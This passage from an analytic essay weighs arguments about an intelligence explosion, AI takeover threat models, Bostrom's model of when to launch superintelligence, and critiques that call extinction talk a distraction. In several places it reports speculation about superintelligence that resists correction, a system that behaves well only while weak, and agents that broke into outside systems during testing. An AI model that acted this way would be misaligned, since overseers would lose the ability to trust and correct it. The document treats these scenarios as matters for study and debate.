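Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are real obstacles to improving the present kind of chip, but they don't show that the limit on machine intelligence is anywhere near the human level, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs.

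Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

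Whether such gains look slow depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Ignoring draws, every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so if a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence, which is a problem both for predictions of a thousandfold increase and for claims that intelligence has grown only slowly.

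### The objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

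Both objections succeed against the example. But the case for an explosion no longer depends on Turing, because AI systems now write code for their successors and researchers can measure how much this helps. Chan and colleagues' argument from numbers of copies also avoids the problem. Part of Thorstad's objection still applies to the new measurements, because a speed-up in 2026 covers only one period of progress and might not continue.

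Bostrom's argument uses an equation in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If a system's contribution to the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. He supports this assumption with the history of computing, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

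Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, as the eighteenfold increase shows, and that capacity is not intelligence. He also finds Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance insufficient. More training data and better hardware would help, but Thorstad sees no reason to think they would help enough. A single insight might produce a superintelligence, but Bostrom gives no evidence that there is one to be found. These objections badly damage Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth. They are weaker against a software intelligence explosion, because the history of chips is poor evidence about algorithms.

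### AI as a normal technology

The doubts of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concern what happens after the research is done. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

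They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organizations. In law, for instance, a laboratory trains a language model, a company turns it into a research tool, and law firms must decide whether to trust it. Each stage can move only so fast, and a better model removes only some of the delay. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan expects the large effects to take decades, not months or years.

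Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "intelligence" muddles the discussion. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split it into capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system is able to do, and power is what it is in a position to do. A model that could run a bank has no power over any bank until somebody gives it access to the accounts. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, treats this distinction as central to the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems will become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent this. Luuk's simulations give their reply some support. In the digital setting, a superintelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast once some steps required authorization.

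They doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a coherent idea. Some tasks have limits that no mind can exceed, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead. In most others, they argue, human performance depends more on learning and tools than on biology. A visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although modern brains are much the same as ancient ones. AI is one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable, as long as they still add something. In chess, where they agree that computers far surpass humans, a grandmaster who overrules the program usually chooses a worse move.

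Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by improving existing protections against hackers and terrorists who might now use AI. They prefer this to preventing superintelligence because the two aims conflict. Preventing superintelligence would require central control over AI and a concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, and they think that defending against these often means making powerful AI more widely available. If AI is a normal technology, drastic controls would make these more likely dangers worse.

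The weak point of AI as Normal Technology is its claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Trials and regulators delay the use of a new drug, but an AI system can break into a computer without anyone's approval. The agents that broke into outside systems in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers little protection against such break-ins. Relying on resilience also assumes that society would survive the first disaster, which Yudkowsky denies in the case of superintelligence.

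### How their expectations fared in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about adoption have held up better than their expectations about research. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported that AI agents had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is useful if it always fails on the same tasks, because people can avoid giving it those, but far less useful if it might fail on any task. He also noted that employment had grown among radiologists and stayed roughly stable among translators. This evidence is early, since the forecast covers decades, and it would look much the same if large changes were a few years away.

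The two have changed their position on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the AI community was nowhere close to it and that their framework would hold even if it happened, though a footnote conceded that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By the following July, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" self-improvement or something similar breaks with the past. He now took seriously the possibility that a company would achieve it soon, but denied that superintelligence would follow. He argued that a system might build its successor just by testing thousands of small adjustments, and that no amount of self-improvement would shorten a clinical trial that takes ten years.

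In the same lecture, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of human creativity, in which somebody finds a surprising connection between distant fields, and he illustrated the gap with a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This claim soon became outdated. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel has since credited AI with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, in a passage quoted on the blog Noahpinion.

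Narayanan's more cautious prediction, that AI would do best where a computer can check the answer, still holds. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that when they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They are founding an organization that will repeat the test with newer models, and its first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement.

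The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman has similar doubts after seeing AI succeed in his field. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts, but nobody has made them sustain one another. He also asks what score a machine could have tried to maximize to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to overturn whole sciences, but AI research may need fewer such revolutions. Patel argues that much of it consists of easy gains that persistent systems can find and check.

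Narayanan and Kapoor's most precise prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. A clear and lasting lead for AI would refute this, but a tie would not.

### Danger without an explosion

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that people concerned about AI safety spend too much time on whether an explosion is coming. One of his reasons is that they could do little to prevent one. Many of them want to slow AI down, but if there is a threshold at which an explosion starts, halving the speed would only delay it from, say, 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't think governments could arrange one. He also doesn't think human alignment research could keep up once the explosion began.

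His arithmetic assumes that people lose their influence at the threshold. That may be too pessimistic, because the early rounds of an explosion would still need chips in data centres that companies own and governments can regulate. If companies and governments could slow AI's progress towards the threshold, they might also be able to slow the explosion after it.

Smith's other reason, which is harder to answer, is that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every human mathematician within about three years, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He expects the present steady pace to make AI superhuman in most domains within fairly few years, and a person who lived through that might not be able to tell it from an explosion.

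If Smith is right, the danger remains even without an explosion. The argument that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals and resist correction does not depend on how quickly it arrives. Thorstad agrees that people can argue for existential risk without an explosion, but he thinks they face three extra difficulties. They have to explain how one system could dominate the world when rivals have time to catch up. They have to show that less powerful machines could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which he points out even all existing nuclear weapons would probably not do. And they have to explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a richer and better-informed generation.

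The steady progress Smith expects would weaken the last two difficulties, because it would still lead to vastly superhuman machines within the lifetimes of people now alive. The first difficulty is more serious. If there were several comparable systems, no single one could easily take over. But humans could lose control to the group, and rivalry between the systems would not necessarily protect humans.

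Even a "slow" arrival might be fast by ordinary standards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling now takes about 25 years, and doing it in four would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano reasoned that before anyone can build an impressive machine, somebody can usually build a slightly less impressive one, so the world should get some warning. He nevertheless considers the risk of an AI takeover exceptionally high.

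A slower pace would let people notice and correct more mistakes. Suppose AI systems start to misbehave visibly at some level of capability, and people can no longer stop them once they are ten times more capable. People would have a little over three months to act if capability doubles every month, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every two years. If a remedy takes a year to develop and test, they would have time for six attempts in the slow case and none in the fast one. A slower pace would also give governments time to pass laws and companies time to learn which tasks they should not hand over to AI.

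The extra time is useful only if people can see the misbehaviour. Yudkowsky fears that a system might behave well only because it is still weak. People would then see no problem for six years and have no reason to look for a remedy.

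## The view that the greater danger lies in delay

People who hold this view think that building superintelligence late, or never, would lead to more deaths than building it soon. Some, including Bostrom, take the danger of a misaligned machine seriously but still think waiting would cause many deaths. Others regard talk of that danger as an attack on technology.

### What Good wanted the machine for

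Good wrote at the start of his 1965 paper that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." According to Gizmodo, people who write about the singularity often quote his passage on the intelligence explosion but almost always leave this sentence out.

Good did little to defend the claim. He thought the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He expected such machines to create social problems, but thought they might solve these as well as the problems created by "microbes and men", presumably disease and war. Good based the paper on talks, one of which he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

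Good based his estimate of the machine's value on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Such a value is a reason to hurry only if the good outcome is likely enough or life without the machine is dangerous enough, and Good did not quantify either. By 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because competition between countries would keep people from stopping the machines.

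### Medicine, other dangers and rivals

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and the effects of ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence could find cures and restore old people to youthful health. He thinks heart surgery is a better comparison for AI development than Russian roulette, which critics often use, because the patient may die on the operating table but will die anyway without the operation.

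Accelerationists use the same deaths to argue against slowing down at all. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) describes a long campaign to demoralize society and lists "existential risk" as one of its names. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

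That accusation is based only on the deaths that AI might prevent, not those it might cause. It also depends on treating AI as a single thing, although a government could slow the development of the largest general models without restricting AI for drug discovery. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from more specialized AI would make waiting much less harmful, but he doubts that it would come quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

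The movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, starts instead from physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a tweet in May 2022 by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) described life as a product of "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and treated this as a reason to accelerate. But even if the physics is right, a physical tendency doesn't give people a reason to help it along. The process could also continue with machines in place of humans, so the argument does little to show that speed protects human survival.

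A better argument from survival is that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks. Bostrom suggests that it could help countries avoid war and defend people against new bioweapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a related objection to its own case for early preparation. The objection is that people should work only on alignment for now, because other problems will stop mattering if a misaligned superintelligence takes over, and an aligned one can solve them. This is not by itself a reason to hurry, since an aligned superintelligence could also solve those problems later, provided people survive until then.

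Other dangers justify hurrying only if they are large or safety research has nearly stopped. Bostrom summarizes a model by Binder, in which people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers reduce humanity's chance of surviving. In one example, the chance of a safe launch is 90 per cent, and dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch to just over 90.09 per cent. Bostrom fears that the other dangers will grow as systems close to AGI make bioweapons and swarms of armed drones easier to build.

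Finally, he worries about who would keep working during a pause. Research might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security might shift it to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. These are good reasons to avoid a badly designed pause, but they don't show that careful developers should go faster, since speeding up to stay ahead of careless rivals may leave them less time to be careful.

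### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive. In the simplest version, they either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, he assumes, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, their chance of dying would stay at about 0.07 per cent a year, like that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

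The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on the 1,400 years, which Bostrom considers a conservative estimate. He repeated it in November 2026 on the podcast of Andreessen's investment firm. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that he has offered no clinical evidence that people could live that long.

The average also doesn't show how extreme the gamble is. At a risk of 96 per cent, launching gives people an average of 56 years rather than 40, but that average combines a 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years with a 96 per cent chance of immediate death. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying now. Some later versions of his calculation therefore give each extra year less weight the longer a life already is.

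People can also wait while research makes a launch safer. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m* before the launch (1/40) and *n* after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. Roughly speaking, they should wait as long as another year of research would save more people than would die during that year.

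These are some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The reductions are relative, so a 10 per cent reduction lowers a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent in the first year. Waiting usually brings little benefit if research makes little progress, and it doesn't need to last long if progress is rapid. Long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate.

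A more cautious version gives less weight to distant years and to additions to already long lives, though it also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as before. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait under this version is 8.4 years, by which time the risk would still be about 21 per cent.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go faster once researchers have an actual AGI to study. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year and 5 per cent after that. This would roughly halve the risk in 16 months. If the risk started at 20 per cent, that would be the best time to launch in the model. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

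These rates are assumptions. The most useful pause may also be the hardest to arrange. Bostrom thinks whoever leads the race is only a few months ahead. A leader that paused for 16 months would lose that lead unless its rivals paused too.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom criticizes the model's account of what people want. In one case the model recommends launching immediately despite a 95 per cent risk, because research is making no progress. Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many also care about what happens to humanity after they die. He criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

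In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would not argue for counting only existing people as the correct view, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should treat the waiting times as a policy. The demand for consent is harder to apply than it looks, because people who would die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to favour an early launch than the young and healthy.

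### How much safety a year must buy

A simpler calculation shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to offset the deaths it allows. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would allow 60 million deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.25 per cent.

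This result holds even if cures arrive years after the launch. If they took ten years, a one-year delay would postpone them to the eleventh, and another year's worth of people would die before they arrived. But superintelligence might prevent only some deaths. If it prevented half, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.38 points, and if it prevented a tenth, by only 0.075 points.

Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the figure, because many of the people who die in any year are old. Suppose superintelligence would give those 60 million people ten more years each, and would raise the average remaining life of the whole population from 40 years to 50. A one-year delay would mean losing 600 million years of life, and extinction would mean losing 400 billion, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by only 0.15 percentage points. But if superintelligence reversed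 ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child. If everyone could expect 1,400 more years, the delay would mean losing 84 billion years and extinction 11.2 trillion, so the figure would return to 0.75 points.

Whether a year of research can achieve this depends on the size of the initial risk. A risk of 0.5 per cent cannot fall by 0.75 percentage points, however long the delay. If the risk is 20 per cent, researchers would have to remove only about a twenty-seventh of it.

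Bostrom's timing model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that 2.5 per cent of them die every year. The real figure is about 0.75 per cent, because deaths are concentrated in old age, so the model exaggerates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. A rate of 1 per cent would allow for the ageing of people now alive. With that rate, an initial risk of 20 per cent and a yearly reduction of 10 per cent, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is more than eight years instead of eight months. If the initial risk is 5 per cent, launching immediately is still best under the formula.

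### Whether a delay can become permanent

People who favour waiting reply that extinction is permanent, whereas a system held back a year too long can still be launched. Waiting also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom includes this benefit in a version of his model with safety tests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 per cent.

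People who die during the delay, however, would never see its benefits. Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, because decision-makers might postpone the launch each time the date approached. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about this outcome if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

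Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters if superintelligence would greatly extend life. On Bostrom's figures, a permanent ban would leave people now alive with 40 more years instead of 1,400, a loss 97 per cent as great as immediate death. A pause with a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent would therefore have to reduce extinction risk by almost a full percentage point to offset that chance alone. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, a reduction of a third of a percentage point would be enough.

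Extinction is permanent, but a ban could be lifted even after everyone now alive has died. This difference matters greatly to anyone who gives weight to future generations, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on such a view, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make existential catastrophe less likely. A ban would be permanent only if someone enforced it forever. Bostrom sees some risk of this, because the system needed to enforce a worldwide ban might develop into a global totalitarian regime.

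## The view that survival is the wrong focus

Two groups of critics think it is a mistake to put human survival first. One wants people to deal with the harm AI already does, and suspects that talk of extinction helps the companies responsible for that harm. The other expects an intelligence explosion but thinks humanity could survive it and still lose most of what makes the future worth having.

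### The harm that AI already does

The Nation lists some of the harms these critics have in mind. Companies use AI to copy artists' work, control their workers, expand surveillance and replace staff with algorithms and underpaid workers in poorer countries. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

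Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader critique in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. They trace the goal of building AGI to the British and American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, "resulting in systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power". If this history is right, it may help explain who wants AGI and whom it would serve. But it cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because people can believe something true for bad reasons.

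Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that a general system can't be tested properly. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) quotes their view that "one cannot design appropriate tests" for a system that is supposed to do everything. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program by using images whose correct diagnosis doctors already know. But nobody can list everything people will ask of a general system, so no set of tests covers it. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a clearly defined purpose. That would also prevent a technological singularity, since an AGI's purpose isn't limited in this way. In practice they are closer to MIRI than their language suggests, because neither wants companies to keep building towards superintelligence.

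In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) separates observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence, and wants governments to concentrate on the former. El Louadi sees little sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, because progress has slowed despite higher spending. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on that test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top. El Louadi also wrote before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, which weakens the evidence against superintelligence but does not make the observable harms any less real.

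### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Gebru and Torres argue that AI companies benefit from talk of existential risk. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they say that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies pose as guardians of humanity's future "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI attracts investment in chips and data centres and is used to excuse the harm they cause. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed AI's damage to the climate by arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute thinks warnings about extinction often have the same effect, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. El Louadi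 adds that the largest companies can present themselves as the only credible protectors and so escape competition and privacy rules.

Companies can gain from grand predictions about their products, but those predictions may still be correct, just as a flood warning may be correct even if it helps a firm sell flood barriers. The charge of self-interest also fits some people better than others. A company that sells AI may attract investors by warning of extinction, but MIRI's researchers want governments to stop the work those investors fund. AI Now claims that even sincere warnings help the industry. That would be true if the warnings brought in more investment and prestige than regulation, but the institute supports the claim with examples, not measurements.

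Many critics of the industry don't dismiss the long-term dangers. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take them seriously but want to hold today's developers and users of AI responsible for what they do. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* predicts that a superintelligence built by the present companies would probably be catastrophic for humanity, with a small elite uploading their minds to computers. On that view, corporate power is one of the main reasons to fear a superintelligence.

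### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated either AI's capability to cause various outcomes or how likely and how serious those outcomes would be, except in the third experiment, where they rated all three.

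The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read. One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

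*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about bias or job losses. They don't show what years of such coverage would do. They also don't show what happens to funding or legislation, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debate. Testing whether one concern displaces another in those settings would require evidence from budgets, parliamentary schedules and the contents of laws.

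People who worry about extinction have access to policymakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI. These events are evidence of influence, but they don't show that present harms received less attention as a result.

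Warnings of extinction may have too little effect on the general public to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, but that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, have a different objection to putting survival first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they reject the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment. They consider an AI takeover a serious danger, but only one of many that an intelligence explosion would bring.

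They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimated in 2025 that the number of AI systems the world could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because each system became ten times cheaper to run and the available computing power grew two and a half times. Allowing for slow experiments, they think a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to increase ten-thousandfold. If AI first matched the whole effort of human researchers and then kept growing 25-fold a year, that increase would take less than three years.

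MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are expensive. A century's worth of mathematics would not by itself produce an army of drones, so the dangers that involve hardware also depend on robotics and manufacturing speeding up, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

To show why speed alone is a problem, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. Technology might move ten times faster, but people would still need just as long to think, negotiate and change their minds.

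### The other things at stake

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how we handle it would greatly affect how good the future is. One is the concentration of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would no longer need their consent. AI could also preserve the regime's values unchanged, so the regime might last an extremely long time.

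New weapons are another challenge. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build such a force quickly and in secret.

The opposite worry is that people might do terrible things to AI systems. Companies may create vast numbers of them without knowing whether they can suffer. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, but companies also have reasons to train their systems to deny having any. Political rights would be hard to design even if everyone agreed that the systems deserved them, because if each system had one vote, whichever one copied itself fastest could win every election.

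Space matters because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A country that claimed the solar system's energy and minerals first could dominate the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think whoever settles another star system could probably defend it easily, so the first division of the stars might be permanent.

New weapons could cause extinction, so anyone who puts survival first already has reason to worry about them. The other three challenges largely concern what kind of future the survivors would have. People could avoid extinction and still end up under a permanent dictatorship, or build an economy that depends on the suffering of digital minds.

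### What can wait for a superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to an aligned superintelligence. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra spending on the manual search for drugs brings only a brief benefit. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in the explosion.

But a superintelligence cannot help with a problem that arrives before it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier when powerful people help. A group that seized power this way would also control any later superintelligence and would have no reason to ask it to restore democracy.

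Other solutions take too long to leave until the last moment. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and early rules can last. The last major agreement on outer space stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new agreements by about 2027. Countries could also give themselves more time by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until a superintelligence had helped them work out how to share what is there.

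Some agreements to share the benefits of superintelligence are possible only while nobody knows who will build it first. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of being first and gaining control of all the world's resources, and that it values a fifth of those resources half as much as the whole, because the first fifth meets its most important needs. A guaranteed fifth is then worth 50 per cent as much to it as the whole, while the gamble is worth only 20 per cent. A rival with an 80 per cent chance might accept the remaining four fifths for the same reason. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing. Such an agreement is difficult to reach because each country has to believe that the other would keep its promise.

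### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need humans. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people even more than voting does.

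Competition could remove that protection. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. This could happen even if no AI system wanted power and each one did exactly what its owner asked. Culture could change in the same way if AI systems made, selected and spread most stories and ideas. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do, but an ideology that spread among AI systems would not have that limit.

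Trying to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. If AI took most jobs, governments could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then live on state payments, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with governments funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that humans control falls from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. People are twice as rich as before, so many might not notice this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until the cost of living had tripled, people could afford only two thirds of what they could at the start, and their disempowerment would be absolute. If prices kept rising, people might eventually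 be unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think gradual disempowerment could end in extinction.

Their claim that influence depends on being useful has partial exceptions. Pensioners have considerable political power although most of them no longer work, but they live among people who do. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, though it was already one before the oil was found. The argument also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

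A more serious objection is that somebody will own the AI systems. If the systems obey their owners, a few rich people will rule, rather than all of humanity losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners could supervise work so fast and complex. Most people would lose their influence whether or not the owners kept theirs.

### The reply that only survivors can repair anything

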